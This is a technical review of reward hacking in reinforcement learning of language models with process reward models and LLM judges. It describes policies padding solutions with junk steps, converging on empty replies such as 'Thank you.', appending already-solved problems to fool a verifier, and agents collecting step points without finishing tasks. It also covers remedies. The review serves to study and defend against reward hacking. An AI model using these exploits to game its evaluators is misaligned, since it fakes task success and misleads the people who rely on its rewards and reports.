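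During training, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct's solutions grew longer and had more steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the policy began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which the PRM scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were just an emoji or a single word such as "nothing" and scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but the step scores still summed to 146.

The PRM correctly gave the junk steps low scores, but when scores are summed, the policy gains by adding any step with a positive score. The high scores for the opening steps weren't clearly wrong either. This PRM was trained on Monte Carlo labels, which measure whether a solution can still succeed, and an empty remark at the start doesn't prevent that.

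Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with nonsense or repetition, then compared their total rewards with those of the originals. Two common remedies, applying a fixed penalty per step and normalising the rewards by length, did not reliably stop padded solutions from ranking above the originals.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections. Clip chooses a threshold η and replaces each step score s with

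reward = min(s − η, 0).

With η = 0.8, the four example steps get rewards of 0, 0, −0.6 and 0. Splitting the good steps leaves the total at −0.6, and adding a junk step that scores 0.15 now lowers it by 0.65. But no step can raise the total, so stopping after the first step, with a total of 0, scores higher than the original solution. Clip therefore relies on the reward for a correct answer to make finishing worthwhile.

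Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets nothing from the PRM because the check of the final answer already covers it. For a solution of K steps, the rewards add up to

(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + … + (s₍K−2₎ − s₍K−1₎) + s₍K−1₎ = s₁.

The example steps earn 0, 0.7, 0.2 and 0, which total 0.9. The PRM can add at most 1 point to the total, however many steps the policy writes.

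This subtraction is the reverse of potential-based shaping, which rewards the later value minus the earlier one. From any step but the last, the remaining rewards add up to that step's own score, so high-scoring later steps no longer add to its credit. The last step gets no credit from the PRM, which leaves a small loophole. Adding a good-looking step before finishing earns up to 1 point more credit than finishing at once, though training remained stable.

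The table gives accuracy on the MATH test problems for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token.

| Reward | Greedy decoding | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Correct answer + outcome reward model | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Correct answer + summed step scores, after one epoch | 11.2% | 14.7% |
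| Correct answer + Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Correct answer + Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Correct answer + Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The corrections prevented the collapse but improved on a plain check of the final answer by only about a point. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the strongest model in the study, with both corrections raised its greedy accuracy on MATH from 83.30% to 83.38%.

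### Training on the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that the sum is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. Developers who choose among finished solutions often rank them by their worst step, so the researchers propose to train on the worst step too. Their method, PURE, transforms each step score r(i) before the usual summation:

r*(i) = r(i) · exp(−r(i)/T) / [sum over all steps j of exp(−r(j)/T)].

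With their setting of T = 0.1, the lowest score gets nearly all the weight. The example score of 0.2 becomes about 0.199 and each 0.9 becomes about 0.001, which total 0.202. Splitting each good step into three would raise the total only to 0.206. A step's credit is the sum of the transformed scores from that step onwards, so the first three steps each get about 0.2 and the last gets almost nothing.

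Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on human step labels and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on the sum of step scores collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five maths tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Training on the minimum step score remained stable for more than 200 training steps and reached 49.3%. Training on ground-truth answers alone reached 48.3% and needed about three times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on 500 MATH problems.

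They trace the collapse to credit for planning. In one response from training, the policy spent three steps planning and six on a solution with several mistakes. This PRM gives negative scores to steps it judges wrong. Under the sum, the three planning steps got credit of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. All six solution steps got negative credit, even those with good scores, because bad scores came after them. Many updates like this make planning more likely and solving less likely, until the policy is "only thinking, not solving". Under the minimum, all nine steps got negative credit, and the first mistake got the most.

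Using the minimum step score delays this kind of exploit but doesn't prevent it. A good plan with no solution still has a higher minimum than a complete solution with one mistake, as the first step alone did in the opening example. Around training step 270, the policy had started to write empty or irrelevant responses, so the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the PRM's rewards kept rising.

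Another failure came from the *baseline*, the typical reward that training subtracts so that only better-than-usual responses become more likely. In one version, Cheng and colleagues took the other responses' average reward per step and subtracted it once for every step. Suppose this average is 0.1 and two responses each have a total reward of 0.6. The first step of a two-step response gets 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, while the first step of a six-step response gets 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The policy learned to put everything into one step, which defeats the purpose of checking step by step. This incentive disappeared when the baseline didn't depend on the number of steps in the response.

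Cheng and colleagues also tried adding true answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems. Training stayed stable and reached the best average, 53.3%, when they used the minimum of the step scores, but it still collapsed at step 25 when they used the sum.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the gain from 49.3% to 53.3% comes from one 40-problem test, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. Without that test, the averages are 45.4% for the PRM alone, 45.3% for true answers alone and 46.0% for the mixture. The evidence from the other two base models is better, since the mixture still leads the PRM alone by about 2.5 points without this test. All these scores are from the best saved checkpoint of each run, so they leave out any later collapse.

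### Four rewards from one verifier

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of turning the same verifier's output into a reward. The verifier is a 14-billion-parameter language model that explains and judges each step in words, then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. The researchers first taught the policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to mark where each step begins and ends. They then trained it with GRPO on groups of 16 solutions per problem.

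The accuracies below are averages over 500 MATH problems and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The policy started at about 30%, and training on true answers raised its accuracy to 38%.

| Design | How it uses the verifier | Accuracy | Exploit without extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Every token gets the same credit, based on the verdict | 41.1% | Appending a solved problem |
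| Step average | 0.4 · share of correct steps + 0.6 · verdict | Lowest of the four | Splitting steps |
| Selective advantage | Credit from the verdict, but zero for steps whose judgement points the other way | 44.0% | Splitting steps |
| Global step reward | 0.8 · credit from the verdict + 0.2 · credit from step rewards divided by the step count | 41.2% | Merging all steps into one |

When step scores were averaged, both the reward and the number of steps kept rising. On a problem about number bases, the policy wrote 19 steps after 80 rounds of training and 39 after 270 rounds, using nine steps for what had previously taken two. Both solutions reached the right answer, but in the longer one the policy listed 14 among the divisors greater than 16 and then had to discard it.

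Splitting a solution into more steps doesn't raise its average step score when every step is correct, because 19/19 and 39/39 are both 1. It can raise the average when some steps are wrong. With two wrong steps, the share of correct steps is 0.895 out of 19 and 0.949 out of 39, which raises the reward by only 0.02. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within the group, and when all 16 solutions get the same verdict on their answers, only the step average differs. If half the solutions score 0.358 and the other half 0.379, their advantages are −1 and +1, as large as if half the answers were right and half were wrong.

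The global step reward, which follows an earlier method by Zha and colleagues, produced the opposite behaviour. In a solution of n steps, each correct step earns 1/n and each wrong step earns −1/n. Policies ended up writing a single step, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to the division, since one correct step earns the full 1. Division alone would not favour this, because ten correct steps at 0.1 each also add up to 1. The baseline creates the preference, as it did in PURE, because the method averages the rewards of all steps in all 16 solutions and subtracts this average once per step.

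Suppose all 16 solutions are correct, eight of them with one step and eight with ten. The average reward per step is 16/88, or about 0.182. The single step gets 1 − 0.182 = 0.82, while the first of ten steps gets 10 × (0.1 − 0.182) = −0.82. Dividing by the spread changes the size of these numbers but not their signs, so equally correct solutions get opposite credit.

### Using only the verdict

Rewarding the verdict alone requires no formula for combining step scores, and it still did better than training on true answers. On a wider set of six maths tests, it averaged 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for true answers. A control run with coin-flip rewards did not improve on the starting model, so the gain comes from the verdicts. Training on true answers may have done worse because checking the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

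The step judgements matter even though they don't enter the reward directly, because the verifier writes them before its verdict. Rahman and colleagues also trained one verifier to give only a verdict and another to judge each step without explaining why. Policies trained on these verdicts reached 33.5% and 34.0%, against 41.1% when the verifier explained its step judgements. Checking each step in detail seems to lead to a better verdict, and the verifier itself learns how much weight to give each mistake.

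The selective advantage scored higher still, at 44.0%, which suggests that step judgements can help when they only filter the credit from the verdict. But the two AIME tests have just 30 problems each, so a lead of three points is weak evidence.

### Exploits that depend on a wrong score

The verdict-only reward failed badly at first. In one problem, the policy had to find how many minutes a woman's morning walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The right answer was 204. The policy answered 2.5, its value for her walking speed, and then multiplied a small matrix by −½, which was not part of the problem. The verifier gave the response full marks.

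Under the verdict-only reward, policies learned to append problems they could already solve, and the verifier judged those instead of the assigned problem. Training rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 training steps for the verifiers that judge steps, while test accuracy dropped to almost zero. The exploit came from a flaw in the verifier, since the reward did not combine step scores. Rahman and colleagues stopped it by rewarding only responses that contained exactly one answer and nothing after it.

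Selective advantage has both kinds of fault. When a solution fails, only the steps that the verifier marks wrong become less likely, so a step marked correct never loses credit, however pointless it is. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept growing. The verifier then missed most of the mistakes in the long solutions, so the filter had almost no effect. More accurate judgements would have made the filter work again, but it still wouldn't have penalized pointless correct steps.

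Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores in a run that kept true answers for some problems. At step 361, the final-answer check began wrongly accepting long, highly repetitive responses, and this error caused accuracy to collapse by step 365. The PRM did not penalize the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it. Treating such responses as wrong helped little because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

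### Why DeepSeek gave up on PRMs

DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 lists PRMs among the company's unsuccessful attempts, as Cheng and colleagues point out. It gives three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because labels from models may be unsatisfactory and human labelling does not scale. Finally, a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek still considered PRMs good at ranking finished responses and guiding searches, but concluded that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were limited compared with the extra computation they require.

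The experiments with PURE and ScalePRM support the worry about reward hacking, since every design that used step scores needed some safeguard. They also suggest that a PRM can help if the rule and the format checks are right. But the policies in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters and worked only on maths problems, so the results don't show that DeepSeek would have succeeded with a better rule.

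### Rewarding the part before the first error

A PRM can also do a smaller job. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use one only to find the first wrong step in solutions whose final answer is already known to be wrong. They take the first step that scores below 0.8 as the error. Each token then gets the following credit, minus the group's average:

- 1 if the final answer is correct
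- 0.5 if the final answer is wrong but the token comes before the first error
- 0 otherwise

Only the position of the first step score below the threshold now matters, not the size of the scores. If the policy fails every attempt at a problem, it can still learn from the good opening steps, whereas GRPO with only final-answer rewards provides no signal. Liu and colleagues found that 88% of 3,000 failed solutions began with at least one correct step, and that the correct opening made up 34% of the steps on average.

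They also tested whether these openings are worth keeping. On 8 of 30 AIME problems, the policy failed in all 32 attempts but then succeeded from at least one of its own correct openings. However, they sampled 32 continuations from each opening, or up to 1,024 further attempts per problem, so some of the successes may reflect the extra attempts.

Policies exploited this rule too. The number of steps rose substantially when Liu and colleagues rewarded everything before the error. Suppose a flawed step is 100 tokens long and the error is in the last 20. The step earns nothing as a whole, but if the policy splits it into five steps of 20 tokens, the first four are correct and their 80 tokens earn credit.

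Liu and colleagues' remedy is to leave the last part of the correct opening unrewarded, up to the length of the prompt. If the prompt is 60 tokens long and the correct opening is 80, only the first 20 tokens of the opening still earn credit. This greatly reduced the number of steps and improved accuracy. They acknowledge that the method still depends on the policy labelling its own steps, and that the length of the cut is a rule of thumb.

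The table compares average accuracy on eight maths tests.

| Policy | Final answers only | Plus average step score | Plus share of steps before the error | Credit before the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, without long reasoning | 42.9% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

Adding the average step score made all three models worse than training on final answers alone. The method in the fourth column also locates the first error but turns the result into a single reward for the whole response. Its lower scores suggest that much of the benefit comes from giving different credit to the text before and after the error.

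### Agents that collect points without finishing

An AI agent that fixes software or fills in web forms may take dozens of actions before it succeeds or fails, so developers often reward intermediate steps. These rewards usually come from hand-written rules or a language model acting as judge, and adding them up gives the agent the same incentive to take more steps.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns that a web agent rewarded for each field it fills in learns to keep filling in fields and never submits the form. He gives no figures for this, but he does for a 14-billion-parameter model he trained to fix bugs in real software, with points for running commands, producing output and editing files. Training was stable for 146 steps, but only about 5% of attempts passed any test.

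Verma concludes that the points rewarded activity instead of repairs. But the average reward stayed roughly flat, slipping from 0.196 to 0.181, so the agent wasn't getting better at collecting points either. The run may be better evidence that the task was too hard for the model than that the agent was farming points.

His remedy is to reward extras such as efficiency only if the agent completes the task or a check confirms real progress. Requiring success for every reward would be too strict, because an agent that never succeeds would have nothing to learn from.

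Another approach is to reward changes in progress. *SWE-MILE* (2026) measures how many of the relevant files a software agent has found and how many tests its code passes, then rewards each step for the change since the previous step. Opening the same file again earns nothing. An agent loses points when it breaks a working feature and regains them when it repairs the feature. This is potential-based shaping, so the rewards add up to the overall progress, however many steps the agent takes.

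*SWE-MILE* weakens this guarantee by limiting the effect of large changes in test results, with different limits for gains and losses. If the limit on losses were tighter, an agent could increase its total score by breaking many tests at once and repairing them one by one.

Other developers add penalties. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that policies often repeat early reasoning steps that are known to earn partial credit, and deducts 0.3 points from responses that repeat themselves without reaching the right answer. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a similar risk in a system that rewards repeated attempts to fix a bug and retest the code, where an agent could mislead the judge by running the same test command several times. The system therefore adds a check that scores each command −1 or 0. Like Clip, this check gives no reward for padding,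 but it also lets an agent avoid penalties by doing less.

Step rewards can also do harm even when the policy doesn't exploit them. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service agent with a reward for each turn of the conversation. Poorly designed rewards lowered its performance by up to 14 percentage points. They found that a reward could distinguish good behaviour from bad and still push the policy in the wrong direction. Their method uses data from the agent's own conversations to set the reward for each turn.

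## Why do some evaluators reward empty or unfinished answers?

Whenever Cheng and colleagues trained a policy on PRM scores alone, it eventually stopped doing mathematics. It answered "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing, and the PRM gave these replies high scores. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM processing text in only one direction. It scores each step from the problem and the steps so far, so it has no information about whether anything will follow.

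This design is right for other uses, such as search. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that a search has to judge a partial solution before its continuation exists. That solution can still be continued, but reinforcement learning uses the same score to reward a response that has already ended.

### Accurate scores can still favour silence

Suppose a policy solves a problem 60% of the time, and every failed attempt contains a wrong step while every successful one has no wrong steps. The policy can make a full attempt, or write one harmless opening sentence and stop. The table gives the average reward for each choice, assuming the step scores are perfectly accurate.

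| Reward | Opening sentence only | Full attempt |
|---|---|---|
| PRM that looks for errors, lowest step score | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Value function, last score | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Value function, lowest score | 0.6 | At most 0.36 |
| Check of the final answer | 0 | 0.6 |

The PRM in the first row scores correctly. An opening sentence contains no error, so it deserves a 1, and continuing with the problem can lower that score but not raise it. A value function gives the opening 0.6, the policy's chance of success if it continues. A full attempt ends at 1 or 0 and also averages 0.6, so stopping and continuing earn the same reward on average. Taking the lowest score across steps makes stopping better again, because a successful attempt then scores at most the 0.6 of its opening and a failed one scores 0.

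If a response's score is the lowest score among its steps, adding steps can never raise it, as Shihab and Afrin (2026) prove in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*. A response therefore can't score higher than its own first sentence.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. Language models seldom answer a maths question with "Thank you.", so a PRM rarely scores such a reply in best-of-N, and a benchmark of full written solutions doesn't include any. Reinforcement learning can produce these replies gradually, because rewarding a slightly emptier response with a slightly higher score makes even emptier ones more likely.

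### Rewording the solution and changing the question

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two families of open PRMs. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is designed to find the first error, so they used its lowest step score. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of success, so they used its last score.

In the first set of tests, GPT-4o edited solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. Four edits leave the reasoning intact and should not change the score, while the other four damage the reasoning or its connection to the question and should lower it. These are the average score changes, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the 7-billion-parameter version of each PRM.

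| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Pairing the solution with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changing the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Inserting an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

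Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluent writing and do not verify reasoning. That conclusion seems too strong for the Qwen model, whose score fell by 0.85 when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution. It fits Skywork better, since its score fell by only 0.15 for an unfounded assumption.

Their account of mismatched questions is also hard to reconcile with these averages. They say Skywork reliably penalises a solution to the wrong question, typically by about 0.8, while Qwen largely misses the mismatch. Yet the averages show a larger drop for Qwen. A peak and an average can differ, but it remains unclear which PRM handles this case better.

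The last row, which is the most relevant to empty answers, shows that removing the question hardly changed the Qwen PRM's scores. The PRM may mainly be checking whether each line follows from the lines before it, and a solution can pass that check without answering the question.

### Two policies trained on PRM scores alone

Tiwari and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, with a PRM's score as the only reward.

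With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had converged to the same response for every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." It could not easily leave this state because every GRPO advantage is zero when all the responses to a prompt are identical.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%. This policy wrote elaborate, flawed solutions. The difference is roughly what one would expect from the two scoring rules. A bare opening contains no error, but on a competition problem it also gives little reason to expect success, so a policy rewarded for apparent progress has to write something that looks like progress.

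To find out how much of the Skywork reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy answer AIME 2025 problems and then rephrased its answers without changing the mathematics.

| Responses | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. The remaining 57% does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, because rephrasing also preserves wrong mathematics, and accuracy on the training problems had hardly changed. The test also did not rephrase the untrained policy's answers as a control. Doing so would probably have had a small effect, because rephrasing lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on ProcessBench, though those solutions were mostly to easier problems.

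These runs are close to a worst case. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3 to 4% is about one problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never solves problems this hard, so GRPO had almost no correct solutions to reinforce. Cheng and colleagues' larger policies, trained on easier problems, improved for more than 200 steps before they collapsed. The AIME runs therefore show what happens when genuine attempts to solve a problem earn very little reward, but they don't show how soon a capable policy would stop making them.

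### Left-to-right scoring is only part of the explanation

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* repeated the PURE experiments with two new PRMs. Both started from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, read left to right, and were trained on the same solutions. One learned from human step labels, and the other from the Qwen model's own probabilities that each step was right or wrong.

Training on scores from the PRM with human labels collapsed in fewer than 50 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Both policies finished training with the unsupervised PRM without any sign of reward hacking, and the smaller one scored about 4 points higher on average than when trained on true answers. A third policy, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, eventually exploited both PRMs.

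Neither PRM could detect the end of a response, so this limitation alone can't determine whether a policy will exploit it within a given number of training steps. The researchers investigated why the unsupervised PRM was robust but did not find the exact cause. With longer training, the policy might still have exploited it.

### Truncated answers and the end-of-sequence token

RLHF has the reverse problem. Developers train the reward model on finished responses but cap the length of the policy's responses, so a response that reaches the cap stops mid-sentence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that regular truncation takes the reward model outside its training data and makes its scores unpredictable.

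*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's early RLHF experiments on summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. The reward model's loss uses only the score at the end-of-sequence token, which marks where a response stops, so only that score is valid. For one summary, the 1-billion-parameter reward model gave −4.87 at the first token, −1.83 at the last word, 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end token. Scores before the end token were almost always negative for every policy and reward model examined, which happens to penalise unfinished text.

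The procedure has four parts:

1. Add the end token to every training response, and use a different token for padding, the filler that brings texts to equal length. Training code ignores padding, so if one token does both jobs, the policy never learns to stop.
2. Let the policy write a fixed number of tokens (53 in this reproduction) and discard everything after the first end token.
3. If there is an end token, use the reward model's score at that position.
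4. If there is none, throw the score away and give a fixed reward of −1.

The last rule is known as the EOS trick. It replaces a meaningless number with a defined one and discourages rambling, but the penalty needs to be lower than the scores of finished responses. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning scored −3.4 for a finished summary, but would have scored −1 if it had run past the limit. Their trained policies still learned to end their summaries, so the high penalty value caused no visible harm there. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) sets the penalty at a much safer −10.

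*Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) reports that a policy wrote longer and longer responses when the end token received no distinct reward. Almost every token received a reward of zero or more, computed from a ratio of two models' probabilities. The researchers stopped the growth by computing the ratio for the whole response and giving all the reward at the end token. This need not have changed the total for a finished response, because the logarithm of the whole response's ratio is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' ratios. The change more likely worked because the policy now received no reward until it ended the response.

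None of this would catch the reply "Thank you.", which ends properly. An end token shows that the policy has stopped writing, not that it has answered the question.

### Judges that see the whole answer

Some developers use a language model to judge whether a response matches a reference answer. Such a judge receives the complete response, so it has the information that a left-to-right PRM lacks. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) nevertheless reports a training run that collapsed in much the same way. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of phrases that introduce a solution without giving one, yet the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them correct.

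Other judges, including well-known commercial models, made the same error. They accepted answers without content from almost never to more than 90% of the time, depending on the judge, the phrase and the set of questions. Using a larger judge or asking the judge to reason before deciding did not reliably reduce the error. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped a great deal in mathematics, where the judge can usually just compare the answer with the reference answer.

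Zhao and colleagues' main remedy was to train on truncated answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary judgements together. The table shows the share of answers with no content that each version accepted.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
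|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the ordinary judgements | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Fine-tuned with the truncated answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the average improvement came from the ordinary judgements, but the truncated answers mattered more for the worst cases. Including the truncated answers did little or no harm to normal judging, as agreement with human judges (Cohen's kappa) was 0.90 with them and 0.91 without them. The test phrases did not appear in the training data, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned openings. But the test used a fixed set of phrases, while a policy in training would keep producing new ones.

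### Which safeguards address the cause?

A PRM could receive an explicit end marker after the last step, together with training examples that stop too soon. Monte Carlo labels for the marker would take almost no compute because nothing can follow it. The label is 1 if the response already contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. A PRM trained to find errors would need a new labelling rule that counts stopping without an answer as an error. The opening sentence in the first table would then score 0 instead of 1. Adding the marker without examples that stop too soon would achieve little, because nothing in the training data would teach the PRM to score early endings lower. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn to do so from truncated examples, though their judges also had a reference answer to compare against.

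A separate completeness check is simpler. In mathematics, a program can withhold reward from any response without a final answer, including an empty reply, whatever the PRM's score. The policy's next shortest option is an opening sentence followed by a guess. This is harder to exploit because a guess can be wrong, but the PRM may have to solve the problem itself to determine whether it is. For essays or advice, there is no simple rule for deciding whether an answer is complete, so the check would need another learned judge with its own weaknesses.

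Cheng and colleagues' solution was to add true answers for about a tenth of the problems, which kept their training stable. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* found this less dependable. With the human-labelled PRM and the same share of true answers, reward hacking still ended at least one run early with each of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of problems may not be enough to stop a policy from giving empty replies. Suppose the process reward model (PRM) gives an empty reply 0.95 and an honest attempt 0.60 on average, and honest attempts are right 70% of the time. A correct answer earns 1 extra point, but only on the tenth of problems with a known answer, and the policy can't tell which those are. Honest attempts then average 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.67, still well below 0.95. Half the problems would need known answers for honest attempts to match empty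 replies. If the gap between the PRM's scores were smaller, fewer would be enough.

The remaining option is an evaluator that reads the whole response before scoring its steps. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) scores every solution twice, once in the normal order and once with the steps reversed. A small extra network sets the weight of each reading at each step. This adds about 5% to the running time when the two readings run in parallel. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the base, the average F1 score on ProcessBench rose from 24.6 to 30.2, and best-of-N selection accuracy rose from 47.4% to 51.3%.

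Reading a solution in reverse might well expose an empty reply, because the PRM starts with the last step, which in training normally contained the final answer, and a lone opening sentence would be out of place as that step. But the published gains are in detecting errors and choosing among finished solutions, and training a policy against such a PRM would be a much harder test. Zhao and colleagues' judges failed despite having access to the full text, as did Rahman and colleagues' verifier, which gave full marks to responses that solved the wrong problem.
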